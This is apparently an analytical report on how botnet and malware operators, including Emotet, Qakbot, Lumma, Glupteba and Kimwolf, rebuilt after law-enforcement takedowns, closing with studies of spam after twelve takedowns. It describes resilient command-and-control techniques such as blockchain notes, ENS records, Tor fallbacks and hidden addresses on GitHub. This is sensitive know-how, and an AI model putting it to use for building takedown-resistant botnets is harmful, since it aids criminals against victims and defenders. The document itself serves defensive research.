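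Conti was one of the most active ransomware groups of 2021. Ladutska and colleagues cite an advisory in which the FBI counted about 400 victim organizations, including hospitals and emergency services. The claim that Conti brought Emotet back comes from AdvIntel, whose view Trend Micro also reported.

*The newer cybercrime triad* (Security Affairs, 2021) summarizes AdvIntel's assessment that Conti's members persuaded Emotet's former operator to start again because they needed a better supply of access to company networks. No other loader had replaced Emotet. Hancitor had not filled the gap, and Qakbot's operators had tried but couldn't provide the same steady service. Several ransomware groups that rented their software to affiliates had meanwhile closed, and AdvIntel thought this was partly because those affiliates depended on poor-quality access. These closures strengthened larger groups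 such as Conti. Binary Defense, another security company, adds from the same assessment that the people who persuaded the operator had been members of Ryuk, and that Emotet's operators rebuilt its control system from their existing code repository.

AdvIntel's explanation fits the timing and the market, and some later evidence supports it. Conti's internal messages leaked in early 2022, and Intel 471 found that "mors", who ran Emotet's spam, reported to a senior Conti manager called "stern". Intel 471 also found that the new Emotet installed only Cobalt Strike or programs used to deliver it, whereas the old one had installed malware for several groups. Conti used Cobalt Strike and had reportedly spent $60,000 to get a valid licence for it.

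Intel 471 also looked for a direct link between Emotet's emails and Conti's attacks between 25 December 2021 and 25 March 2022, and found that more than a dozen of Conti's targets had received Emotet spam. This is weak evidence by itself, because Emotet's operators sent spam to so many organizations that some overlap was likely, and some of the victims were still receiving it after Conti had listed them on its website.

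The sources disagree about how closely the two groups were tied. Intel 471 says Emotet's spam operation was independent and not under Conti's leadership, which seems inconsistent with its own finding that "mors" reported to "stern". CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers suggested that the group behind TrickBot, Ryuk and Conti might have taken over Emotet. AdvIntel later called Emotet an exclusive Conti tool from November 2021 until June 2022, according to The Hacker News (2022). But Bitsight's *Emotet Botnet Rises Again* reports that the returned Emotet also delivered Qakbot, and Trend Micro thought Emotet's operators might be choosing industries that would attract new customers.

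The leaked messages make it very likely that Conti and Emotet worked closely together after Emotet's return. The claim that Conti proposed the return still depends on AdvIntel's account. Emotet's operators had their own reasons to return, since ransomware groups were willing to pay for access and few competitors could supply it.

### How large the new Emotet became

By March 2022 Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 separate Emotet bots since the return, less than a tenth of the 1.6 million infected computers that police found before the takedown. But the police figure covers nine and a half months, while Black Lotus Labs had been counting for less than four, and there were few bots during the first two. The police also used records from Emotet's own servers, whereas Black Lotus Labs observed traffic across Lumen's network.

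Daily counts are a fairer comparison, because Black Lotus Labs had also tracked the old botnet. It saw an average of 40,000 bots a day in 2019. In early March 2022 the daily count fell to 2,855 and then recovered to 6,435, about a sixth of the 2019 average. That fraction probably understates Emotet's recovery, because the count had been higher before the drop. The number of servers had recovered further. Black Lotus Labs counted roughly 200 in the first four months after the return, compared with more than 300 in May 2019 alone. Outer-tier servers stayed active for an average of 29 days, down from 38.

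Ladutska and colleagues at Check Point give a much higher estimate, putting Emotet's activity in late 2021 at no less than half its January 2021 level. Black Lotus Labs could find few bots at that time. Both findings could be right if Check Point was measuring attempted infections, because a small number of bots can send a lot of spam. Bitsight saw Emotet send spam to more than 3 million email addresses after March 2022 and found more than 300,000 stolen email logins.

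Later counts are higher still. Kaspersky (2022) reported that Emotet's activity grew by more than 200 per cent in March 2022. SensorsTechForum's *Emotet Malware Activity 2022* (2022) cites an AdvIntel total of 1,267,598 infections for the year so far, with peaks in February to March and June to July. That would put the new Emotet close to its old size, but the total could include machines infected more than once. Evidence from Black Lotus Labs suggests that Emotet was well below its former strength four months after its return, but how far it recovered after that is uncertain.

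### After Conti

Conti "acquired" TrickBot early in 2022, according to Intel 471, and broke up that June, according to AdvIntel. At least some of the people involved seem to have kept working. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* reports that researchers linked Bumblebee, a loader first seen in 2022, to the operation behind TrickBot. The United States and Britain sanctioned TrickBot members in September 2023, more than a year after Conti broke up.

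Emotet outlasted its main customer. After June 2022, AdvIntel attributed its infections to two other ransomware groups, Quantum and BlackCat. Emotet's operators then stopped sending spam for about four months. When they resumed later that year, researchers saw hundreds of thousands of attacks a day, and Emotet was installing IcedID, a loader it had also delivered before the takedown.

Emotet's operators had already taken breaks like this before the police action, including one in the summer of 2019. Bitsight says that the breaks usually came while the operators were updating the malware and that a surge of new spam tended to follow. Even several months without spam were therefore weak evidence that Emotet's operators had given up.

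## Qakbot after the 2023 takedown

Qakbot's operators also took long breaks. They usually stopped sending spam each summer and resumed in September, and in 2023 they stopped around 22 June, according to Team Cymru's *Visualizing Qakbot Infrastructure Part II* (2023). The FBI and its partners in six European countries took control of the botnet before that break ended.

Qakbot was one of the oldest loaders still in use. Zscaler's *Tracking 15 Years of Qakbot Development* (2024) traces it to 2008. Its operators used it mainly for bank fraud until 2019, when they began giving ransomware groups access to infected networks for a share of the ransoms. In one chat from September 2022, a partner calculated a Qakbot administrator's share by deducting 12 per cent from 143.5 bitcoins and halving the rest, which left 63.14 bitcoins, about $1.6 million at the August 2023 price. In other cases the administrators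 received 10 per cent. An FBI agent quoted these chats in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023) to get permission to seize the group's cryptocurrency.

### Operation Duck Hunt

Qakbot's bots reached the main command server only through other computers. Each bot carried a list of 10 to 20 other infected computers that worked as relays, and it tried to contact them every one to four minutes. The relays passed its messages to rented servers, which forwarded them to the command server.

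An FBI agent's affidavit describes the plan for taking over this system (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023). The FBI had already broken into computers that Qakbot's administrators used, and it knew the botnet's encryption keys. It would use Qakbot's own commands to replace the software on each relay with a version that used a new key, locking the operators out. It would then tell the relays to forward all traffic to an FBI server. When a bot next checked in, that server would send it an uninstaller.

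Sophos' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* reports that at 23:27 UTC on 25 August 2023, researchers at the security company Secureworks saw the botnet start sending out a program that shut Qakbot down. At about the same time, some of the operators' servers stopped responding and others changed. The replacement servers needed a certificate to sign their messages, because Qakbot had used digital signatures since 2016.

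*QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (Eckardt, 2023) found that the uninstaller only sent the running copy of Qakbot a command to quit. That was enough because of how Qakbot avoided detection. When it started, it deleted its own file and the setting that made Windows launch it. It put them back only when the user shut the computer down, so a copy that had already quit could not restore them.

Eckardt also found two cases in which the uninstaller would fail. It crashed on computers without a common Microsoft software library, which was most likely to be missing on older versions of Windows. And copies of Qakbot from before November 2022 did not recognize the command that delivered it. Most of these leftover bots were probably harmless, since they could reach either no server or one the police controlled. As with Emotet, any other malware on the computer stayed there.

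The best-known figure from the operation is 700,000 infected computers, but it's not clear how many of them were still infected in August. The FBI agent counted about 700,000 computers that were actively infected at some time between September 2022 and mid-June 2023, and thought about 200,000 in the United States were still infected in June. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) instead describes more than 700,000 infections recorded in the operators' database over four years, some of them probably on researchers' test machines. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that the operation removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of computers.

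Police also seized more than 50 servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* puts the seized cryptocurrency at about $8.6 million. The FBI had found the details of 20 wallets on an administrator's computer, in a folder that normally holds Windows update files. The Justice Department would not say whether anyone had been arrested or questioned.

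### Phishing that continued through the takedown

Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, found that people connected with Qakbot were still sending phishing emails after the takedown. The emails delivered Ransom Knight, ransomware that its makers rented out, and Remcos, which gives an intruder remote control of a computer.

Talos made the connection through Windows shortcut files, which can record the serial number of the drive they were created on. It had seen the same serial number in two earlier Qakbot campaigns. After Talos published this method in January 2023, the people behind the campaigns began wiping such details from their files. In August the number appeared again, in shortcuts disguised as urgent invoices and bank transfers.

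Talos had "moderate confidence" that the people behind Qakbot were responsible. The serial number points to a particular computer, which someone else may have been using by then. It is also odd that people who had learned to wipe this information would leave it in, although they may have been careless. Talos calls the senders both Qakbot "affiliates" and the threat actors behind Qakbot, so its evidence doesn't show whether the developers took part or only people who had spread the malware for them.

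This campaign had started in early August, about three weeks before the takedown, so it was not really a return. Talos concluded that the FBI had hit Qakbot's control servers but not the systems that sent its emails. The campaign supports that conclusion, although investigators had also investigated the email operation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023), the FBI had found two servers that the group used for phishing and two more that held email stolen from companies, including 333 gigabytes from a single victim. The authorities also gave the anti-spam organization Spamhaus data on the hijacked email accounts that had spread Qakbot. In *Qakbot* (2023), Spamhaus asked email providers to reset the passwords.

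People who had spread Qakbot could also switch to other malware. The security company Red Canary expected this and named IcedID and Pikabot, a loader similar to Qakbot, among the likely replacements. Trend Micro's *Black Basta-Affiliated Water Curupira’s Pikabot Spam Campaign* reports more Pikabot phishing in the last quarter of 2023. But the group behind the phishing had already used Pikabot early that year and had paused from late June to early September, so the end of that pause, rather than the Qakbot takedown, may explain part of the increase.

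### A new version of the malware

Qakbot reappeared on 11 December 2023, when Microsoft found a small phishing campaign against the hospitality industry. The sender posed as an employee of the US tax authority, the IRS. A link in the attached PDF downloaded a digitally signed Windows installer, which ran Qakbot. The Hacker News (2023) reports that the malware was generated that day and had a version number, 0x500, that Microsoft had not seen before.

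Zscaler found that the new version of Qakbot ran on 64-bit Windows, encrypted its traffic with a different algorithm and hid its internal text in a more complicated way. These changes mean it was not an old copy that the uninstaller had missed. Zscaler also lists build 326 from 11 December and build 361 from 13 December, so somebody was still working on the code after the campaign began. Vumetric's *Qakbot's backbot* (2023) reports that two researchers at the security company Proofpoint saw only "minor tweaks" in the new features.

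Development of Qakbot continued into the new year. Sophos studied samples from December and January, one of which displayed a fake Adobe installation window and ran the malware whichever button the user clicked. The developers had also restored a check for virtual machines, which analysts use to run malware. But Computer Weekly's *New variants of Qakbot malware under development* (2024) reports that Sophos had seen only a few samples, and that security software could block them with existing signatures. The samples look more like tests than a serious attempt to rebuild the botnet.

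It is less certain who did this work. Zscaler attributed the new version to the same group as before. Andrew Brandt of Sophos more cautiously attributed it to "someone who has access to Qakbot's original source code". The technical evidence supports Brandt's wording. Someone who had only the finished program could have sent it out again or made small changes, but would have struggled to produce a 64-bit version with new encryption within months. The original developers are the obvious candidates, since they had the code and were apparently free. But a former colleague could have kept a copy, or the developers could have sold one.

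The emails are another clue, though a weak one. Germán Fernández, a researcher at the security company CronUp, noticed that the PDF used the same template as one that Pikabot's operators had sent a few days earlier. The same people may have distributed both programs, but a template is easy to copy, and people who distribute malware often didn't write it.

The new samples show that the malware had returned and that someone was developing it, but not that anyone had rebuilt a large network of infected computers. News reports nevertheless tended to treat the samples as the return of the whole botnet. Lyons, for example, wrote that three months after the takedown "the botnet was back".

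### The charges against Rustam Gallyamov

In May 2025 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow. They alleged that he had developed and controlled Qakbot since 2008 and led the group behind it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* announced the charges but did not mention an arrest. No court has tested the allegations.

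According to prosecutors, Gallyamov and his partners carried on after the takedown but changed how they got into companies. "Instead of a botnet", the Justice Department wrote, they used tactics such as "spam bomb" attacks, in which intruders flood an employee's inbox with unwanted email and trick staff into giving them access to the company's systems. Prosecutors allege that Gallyamov organized such attacks in the United States as late as January 2025, and that the group installed Black Basta and Cactus ransomware on victims' computers.

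If this is true, it is stronger evidence than the phishing Talos found that the operators returned, because it concerns the group's alleged leader and covers more than a year after the takedown. The phishing began before the takedown and might have been the work of affiliates. The allegation doesn't settle who compiled the December samples. An FBI official said Gallyamov kept finding other ways to supply "his malware" to ransomware gangs, which suggests he still had the code, but the Justice Department's announcement does not mention the new version.

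The government also asked a court to let it keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency that it had seized from Gallyamov. Most of the increase since the $8.6 million announced in 2023 came from the rising price of bitcoin. But the FBI had also seized 30 more bitcoins and $700,000 in other digital currency in April 2025, so the group must have kept some of its money through the first seizure or earned more afterwards.

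### Whether Qakbot regained its former size

Before the takedown, Qakbot was one of the most common kinds of malware in the world, according to two security companies. ReliaQuest reported that it accounted for nearly a third of the loaders seen in the first half of 2023, and Check Point had ranked it among the three most common kinds of malware for ten months in a row.

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Q3 2023* (2023) reports that the number of Qakbot control servers fell by 41 per cent in the third quarter of 2023. That figure probably understates the takedown's effect, because the FBI acted nearly two-thirds of the way through the quarter. Qakbot's summer break also makes it hard to compare spam from just before and just after the operation. December is a better test, because Qakbot would normally have been active for about three months by then. The new campaign had begun, but Check Point's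 ranking for that month did not include Qakbot, according to Global Security Mag's *December 2023’s Most Wanted Malware*.

Qakbot almost certainly never regained its former size. These figures stop at the end of 2023, so they can't rule out a later recovery, but a botnet that again supplied a third of the world's loaders would have been hard to miss. In 2025 the prosecutors described a group that worked without a botnet, and they had every reason to mention one if it existed.

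It's not known whether Qakbot's operators tried to rebuild and failed or decided they no longer needed to. The December samples fit either explanation. Emotet's operators had restarted with bots that TrickBot's operators supplied, and there is no sign that anyone did the same for Qakbot. But the Qakbot group's income came from ransoms, and the botnet was only one way into the companies that paid them.

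Operation Duck Hunt destroyed the Qakbot network, and measured by the number of infected computers, it was a lasting success. But if the prosecutors are right, the network's owners were still attacking companies in 2025. How much harm the operation prevented is harder to estimate. Before the takedown, prosecutors linked Qakbot to 40 ransomware attacks in 18 months, and the administrators' records covered ransoms of about $58 million, but there is no comparable figure for the spam bombing. Spam bombing probably takes more work per victim, because someone has to deceive each company's staff, whereas Qakbot could infect thousands of computers and let its operators pick the most valuable.

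Unlike Emotet's operators, who rebuilt their botnet, Qakbot's operators largely gave up copying, if the allegations are true, and kept attacking companies.

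## How operators redesign control channels and hosting after a seizure

If the American charges are true, Qakbot's leaders gave up their botnet and found other ways to break into companies. Other operators kept their malware and rebuilt whichever part of the system the police had reached. The replacements had drawbacks and gave defenders new targets.

### Lumma's move to Russian hosts

Lumma's operators rent the malware to customers, who use it to infect computers and steal passwords. Until May 2025 the operators relied heavily on Cloudflare, an American company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors. Visitors see Cloudflare's internet address instead of the site's own. This protects ordinary sites from attack, but according to Cloudflare it also hid the server where Lumma's operators collected stolen files. Cloudflare repeatedly suspended their accounts and put a warning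 page in front of their domains. In February 2025 it saw the malware getting past that page, so it added a test the malware could not pass.

The takedown of Lumma in May removed about 2,300 domains, including five that administrators and customers used to log in, according to Trend Micro's *Back to Business*. The police could not seize the main server because of the country it was in. On 24 May, Lumma's developer wrote on a criminal forum that the police had instead broken into the server, probably through a flaw in its remote-management component, and had wiped its disks and backups twice. The developer said they had also put up a fake login page to collect visitors' internet addresses and gain access to their webcams. The developer claimed to have since recovered the server and disabled the remote-management component, but this deserves some caution because the developer had customers to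 reassure.

Lumma's operators also changed suppliers. SecurityWeek reports that Trend Micro found hundreds of new control addresses in the weeks after the takedown. A few of Lumma's domains still used Cloudflare, but the operators spread the rest across other companies, including Russian data centers such as Selectel. Trend Micro thinks the operators wanted hosts that might respond less readily to police. The operators moved their business from public criminal forums to more private channels as well.

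These changes probably made Lumma easier to block. Blocking Cloudflare is impractical for most companies because so many legitimate sites use it, but many Western companies would lose little by blocking a Russian data center. Private sales channels also make it harder for new customers to find the seller.

The operators could evidently keep going despite these drawbacks. Trend Micro saw the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dip only slightly in May and return to its usual level by July. But this figure counts infection attempts by Lumma's customers, not the stolen passwords that the operators failed to collect while their servers were down.

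Later in 2025 somebody published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro recorded a "marked decline" in activity this time, and many customers moved to two rival programs, Vidar and StealC. Activity rose again from the week of 20 October. By Trend Micro's measurements, exposing the alleged members hurt Lumma more than the loss of 2,300 domains did. An operator can buy new domains cheaply, but customers who no longer trust a seller can rent from someone else.

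### Operation Endgame and Danabot

Police and technology companies had attacked Emotet, TrickBot and Qakbot one at a time, and Emotet's operators recovered by borrowing TrickBot's bots. Operation Endgame, which Europol and Eurojust coordinate (CERT-EU, *Cyber Brief (November 2025)*, 2025), targets several malware networks at once. Its first phase, in May 2024, disrupted SmokeLoader, IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot and Bumblebee (Zscaler ThreatLabz, *Operation Endgame 2.0*, 2025). On 22 May 2025, the authorities announced a second phase that included Danabot.

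Danabot began in 2018 as malware for stealing bank logins, and its operators also rent it out. ZeroFox reports that researchers saw a new version on 10 November 2025, nearly six months after the takedown. *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (Paganini, 2025) credits Zscaler with discovering this version, numbered 669.

DanaBot's operators had rebuilt their control servers, some with ordinary internet addresses and others reachable only through Tor. Tor passes traffic through several volunteers' computers so that neither end can see where the other is. No registrar issues Tor addresses, so police cannot ask one to hand an address over, and they must find the server some other way before they can seize it. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) adds that the operators controlled infected machines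 through "backconnect" nodes, to which the machines themselves open the connection.

Tor is slower than a direct connection. Few people have a reason to use it on an office computer, so a company can watch for Tor traffic or block it, although most households won't. Ordinary addresses are as easy to seize or block as the old ones were.

It is unclear how much of the old Danabot came back. ZeroFox says the takedown removed 300 Danabot servers and 650 Danabot domains, but Eurojust gave a similar number of servers for the whole week's action against several kinds of malware, so ZeroFox's figures are probably totals for that whole action. Like Qakbot's December samples, version 669 shows that someone was still developing the malware, but not how many computers it had infected.

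### Glupteba and the Bitcoin ledger

Lumma's operators replaced domains faster than the police took them. Storing the address on a blockchain is a more ambitious solution.

A blockchain is a public list of transactions copied across thousands of computers. Once those computers accept an entry, no company or court can delete it. A Bitcoin transaction can also carry a short note with any content. An operator can put a server's encrypted address in such a note and program the bots to look for the latest note from a particular Bitcoin account, or wallet. Only someone with the wallet's private key can post from it, so defenders can't insert an address of their own.

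Glupteba's operators had been using the blockchain this way since at least 2019. Their botnet stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency and let customers send internet traffic through infected machines. Google's *New action to combat cyber crime* estimated in December 2021 that the botnet included about one million Windows computers. The bots normally contacted their servers directly and checked the blockchain only if those servers stopped answering. The method cost very little. The security company Nozomi Networks found that in February 2020 the operators emptied their first wallet, which held $36.18.

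Google and several hosting companies took down Glupteba's servers and put warning pages in front of its domains. Google had also closed 1,183 user accounts and removed about 63 million Google Docs that helped distribute the malware. It sued two men in Russia it believed were the operators. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* predicted that the operators would try to regain control of the botnet through the blockchain.

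Google announced its action on 7 December. According to Nozomi's timeline, the operators posted a new domain that same day and others on the 8th and 9th. But an ordinary domain can still be seized even if the note containing it is permanent. On the 12th and 13th the operators posted Tor addresses, which Nozomi had not seen them do before. They posted two more ordinary domains at the end of the month and then stopped.

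The bots could still look up new addresses on the blockchain, but the campaign ended within a month. Nozomi believes Google's action was responsible but does not explain exactly how. The operators had lost servers and many of the accounts that brought in new victims, which the blockchain could not replace.

The operators started again in June 2022. Nozomi's tables list 17 wallets for the new campaign, compared with four for the previous one, and about ten times as many Tor servers. Every address they posted on the blockchain from June to August was a Tor address, but from the end of September they posted ordinary domains again. They may have found Tor too slow or unreliable, or some victims' networks may have blocked it.

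Nozomi concluded from the botnet's wallets and servers that Google's action had probably not been a severe blow, because the operators were now working "on a much larger scale". Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet*, published around the same time, reported 78 per cent fewer infected machines than a year before. Both can be true, since anyone can easily create more wallets, while infecting a million computers takes time. Google had an interest in reporting success, but it also admitted that the operators had resumed work on some non-Google platforms. Unit 42 found that Glupteba spread more widely from December 2022 and reached organizations in at least 11 countries during 2023, so Google's figure may describe a low point.

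The blockchain also exposed the operators' server changes. Nozomi searched every Bitcoin transaction for notes it could decrypt with keys from Glupteba's malware, and reconstructed more than three years of those changes. A defender who keeps running this search can learn about each new server as soon as the bots do, then block its address or ask the host to shut it down.

The private keys are another target, and they once seemed to be for sale. According to the court order quoted in Security Affairs' *Google won a lawsuit against the Glupteba botnet operators*, the defendants did not have "the private keys", but a company called Valtron would provide them if Google settled. KrebsOnSecurity describes this part of the case as an offer to dismantle the botnet in return for payment. The judge ruled against the defendants and ordered them and their American lawyer to pay Google's legal fees.

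An ordinary web page can direct bots to a new server, as a blockchain can. Since April 2026, the operator of a botnet called PoeLLM has hidden his server's address in a poem on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026), certain words in the poem stand for the numbers in the address. The operator has edited the poem 11 times, and each edit sent the bots to a new server. This method is free and the address is easy to change, but GitHub can delete the poem at any time.

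### Kimwolf before and after the seizure

Kimwolf, a botnet made up mainly of Android TV boxes, uses the Ethereum blockchain, which has its own directory of names. Its operators reach the boxes through services that rent out home internet connections. These connections lead into the home network, where some boxes accept installation commands without a password. The operators use the infected boxes for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood websites with traffic until the sites stop working, and rent the boxes to other criminals.

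Kimwolf repeatedly lost control domains to takedowns in late 2025. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese research group XLab, counts at least three by unknown parties, while Unit 42 counts two in December. XLab took over one domain on 1 December, and Security Affairs' *Massive Android botnet Kimwolf infects millions, strikes with DDoS* reports that about 1.83 million internet addresses contacted it on 4 December, the busiest day. XLab could count the bots but couldn't command them because, as CyberInsider explains, they accept orders only from a server with a valid digital signature.

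Unit 42 discovered version 7 of Kimwolf on 3 February 2026. Its bots find their server through the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which links a readable name to information such as an internet address. As CyberScoop explains, no registrar controls an ENS record, because the Ethereum blockchain holds it. The operator can change the record whenever they lose a server. XLab had seen Kimwolf use ENS names before Unit 42 found version 7.

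The bots reach ENS by trying, in random order, five public services that let programs read the Ethereum blockchain. If the lookup fails, they use a Tor address. Unit 42 says the developers designed this system in direct response to the December takedowns. The developers also put the connection code in a separate component, which they can update without replacing the rest of the malware.

Two other changes had less to do with takedowns. The developers made some of the attack traffic look like visits from the Chrome browser, so websites have more trouble filtering it out. They also removed the code that searched for new victims and broke into them. Separate programs now do that work, so version 7 cannot spread by itself.

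The new design has several weak points:

- The public Ethereum services are legitimate businesses, and they could refuse to answer queries about Kimwolf's names. Two samples also used a sixth service, which Unit 42 thinks the operators probably run themselves. It has a single internet address at a cheap hosting company, so it would be easier to shut down.
- A TV box has little reason to contact Ethereum or Tor, so a network administrator can spot an infected one. Unit 42 advises companies to watch for this traffic instead of blocking the Ethereum services outright, since other programs may need them.
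- The ENS record still has to point to a real server. Unit 42 found 22 machines that shared one cryptographic key, all on the same network in Saint Petersburg. The shared key made the whole group easy to identify, and the operators depended on a single host to keep it running.
- Kimwolf needs a way into people's homes. The security startup Synthient helped to close a serious weakness that the operators had used to spread it, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) credits the researchers with slowing the botnet's growth dramatically.

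On 19 March 2026, U.S. authorities seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure belonging to four botnets: Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the four had together infected more than three million devices. Police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators at the same time.

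The sources disagree about how separate these botnets were. Unit 42 says the same operators ran Aisuru and Kimwolf, using different code for different kinds of device. KrebsOnSecurity describes all four as rivals competing for the same vulnerable machines.

Canadian police searched a house in Ottawa on the day of the seizure. On 20 May they arrested its occupant, 23-year-old Jacob Butler, on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity had named him in February after tracing his email addresses and forum accounts. According to the American complaint, which relies on similar evidence, including internet addresses, payments and chat messages, he did little to keep his criminal identity separate from his real one. No court has tested the charges. If they are true, Butler's carelessness allowed a journalist to identify him, even though no court could delete his botnet's control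 address.

Unit 42 added the March seizure to its report in August, but its observations of version 7's servers end in early February, so they do not show that version 7 survived the seizure. The American warrants covered domains registered in the United States and probably could not have been used to seize ENS names or servers in Saint Petersburg. Unit 42 does not say whether anyone from the original group, or anyone with a copy of its code, has kept version 7 running since the arrest.

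### Volt Typhoon's attempts to rebuild

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers. The group disguised its break-ins at American utilities and other critical infrastructure by using a botnet of home and small-office routers, which made the traffic seem to come from ordinary American addresses. In December 2023 the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of these routers under a court order. The U.S. Department of Justice said most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. The FBI also blocked the routers from contacting the control network, but a router lost this protection and could be reinfected if its owner restarted it.

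The operators tried within days to retake the routers, but largely failed. Black Lotus Labs saw a short burst of attacks on Netgear routers in December 2023. Its parent company, Lumen, blocked traffic to the botnet's known servers across its network, and in February 2024 the researchers judged that this part of the botnet was no longer effectively active. The security company SecurityScorecard reported in November 2024 that the group was rebuilding with old Cisco and Netgear routers. This second attempt had some success, though it is unclear how large the new network became.

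Volt Typhoon's operators do not need customers or ransom payments, so seizing their money or exposing them to buyers would do little. Arrests are also unlikely while they stay in China. It would help more if owners replaced their routers with supported models, because the group could otherwise infect the old ones again.

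## How much criminal activity returns after takedowns

Emotet, Lumma and Volt Typhoon are well documented because their operators tried to rebuild while many people were watching, but a few famous cases can't show how much crime usually comes back. To estimate that, researchers have to choose a measure to compare before and after a takedown, and the answer depends heavily on which measure they choose.

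### What researchers can count

The McColo shutdown of 11 November 2008 cut off the control servers of six major botnets. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) cites reports that spam fell by two-thirds, but published estimates ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus saw attempted deliveries fall by about 60 per cent, and thought the low figures probably came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had rejected most of it.

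Clayton studied the email reaching a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers to see whether the shutdown had mainly removed spam that was easy to block anyway. He confirmed the fall in spam, but it affected some of the provider's improvised detection methods much more than others. If much of the missing spam would have been blocked anyway, users gained less than the headline figure suggests.

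The fall in spam was temporary. When McColo found a new connection for a few hours, Spamhaus saw the bots sending spam again. After that connection closed too, the operators needed about four months to recover. By the second half of March, Google's email-filtering division was seeing as much spam as before the shutdown (Hines 2009, *Google*).

Other measures are also imperfect. A count of infected machines includes those that no one controls anymore, such as the computers still infected with Sality. The number of new servers can rise because defenders are doing well, as TrickBot's did when Microsoft kept disabling the old ones. Download counts usually cover only one security company's customers. Counts of DDoS attacks come from sensors that detect only some kinds of attack, or from figures that attack sellers publish about themselves.

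### Spam after 12 takedowns

In 2015 Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues published a study of 127 billion spam messages sent over a decade from 260 internet providers in 60 countries. The messages had arrived at a spam trap, a domain whose email addresses nobody has ever published or used, so everything it receives is spam. *Evidence-based Cybersecurity* (Edwards, 2016) describes the study in more detail.

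The researchers counted senders instead of messages. For each provider $i$ in week $t$, they divided the number of internet addresses that sent spam, $A$, by the provider's number of customers, $C$. They called the result "wickedness":

$$W_i(t) = \frac{A_i(t)}{C_i(t)}$$

Wickedness is a rough measure of how many of a provider's customers have infected computers. It can change wildly from week to week. At one provider in Pakistan, it rose more than 800-fold in a single week. Simply comparing the weeks before and after a takedown could therefore lead researchers to mistake an ordinary jump for an effect of the takedown.

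To deal with this, the researchers first predicted each provider's wickedness from its level a week earlier and from factors such as national income and the provider's position in the internet. They then added a term for each of the weeks following each takedown:

$$\ln W_i(t) = \text{prediction} + \sum_k \sum_{j=0}^{6} \gamma_{kj}\, B_k(t-j) + \text{error}$$

Here $B_k(t-j)$ is 1 if takedown $k$ happened $j$ weeks earlier and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{kj}$ is the takedown's effect in that week. Its total effect is $e^{\sum_j \gamma_{kj}} - 1$, so weekly effects that sum to 0.37 mean a rise of about 45 per cent.

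| Takedown | Method | Change in first week | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Communications cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa, December 2009 | Control servers taken over | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac, March 2010 | Communications cut | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com, October 2010 | Closed by its owners | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab, October 2010 | Servers seized, operator arrested | −11.8% | −17.2% |
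| Rustock, March 2011 | Servers seized | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood, April 2011 | Communications cut | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Communications cut | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos (new version), April 2012 | Communications cut | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp, June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum, July 2012 | Communications cut | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, January 2013 | Communications cut | −21.7% | +113.8% |

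The number of spam senders fell in the first week after six of the 12 takedowns. After six weeks it was lower in only three cases, and for Waledac the difference was small. Beyond six weeks the researchers found no further changes they could attribute to a takedown. Some takedowns came so close together that the figures for Bredolab, Coreflood and Grum include part of the previous takedown's effect.

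The two large falls that lasted, after Bredolab and Rustock, both followed the physical seizure of servers. Ife and colleagues cite this as evidence that seizures work better than other methods, which may be true, but two cases are not many. Both falls also happened within a few months of December 2010, when spam worldwide began a long decline that Edwards attributes partly to better filters. He thinks such measures reduced spam more than botnet takedowns did. Another such measure was Visa's decision to tighten its rules after researchers found that a handful of banks processed most payments from spam victims.

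The increases are harder to explain, since cutting off a botnet doesn't by itself create new spammers. Edwards suggests that operators who lost machines in one region may have looked for replacements elsewhere. Six weeks after the McColo shutdown, there were fewer senders in Belarus and more in Romania, Hungary and Russia. But the method counts anything unusual in those six weeks as an effect of the takedown, including a new campaign by an unrelated group. Edwards accepts that his model can't establish causes. The two largest increases, after Grum and Virut, also date from a period when data from the trap and Spamhaus showed different trends in spam.

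After the McColo shutdown, the number of spam senders and the volume of spam changed very differently. In the first week the number of senders fell by 17 per cent, while volume fell by about 60 per cent. After six weeks there were 45 per cent more senders than expected, but Google's volume figures didn't recover until March. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009), a study based on a security company's records, reports fewer spammers but a full recovery in volume. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a small number of busy machines can send a large share of the spam.

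### Downloads of Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre

Ife and colleagues instead studied downloads, using records from 12 million Symantec customers for one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. The records listed the files each computer downloaded, the servers they came from, and the programs that fetched them. During that year the authorities acted against Dridex, which stole banking passwords, against Dorkbot, and against Dyre, which the loader Upatre installed.

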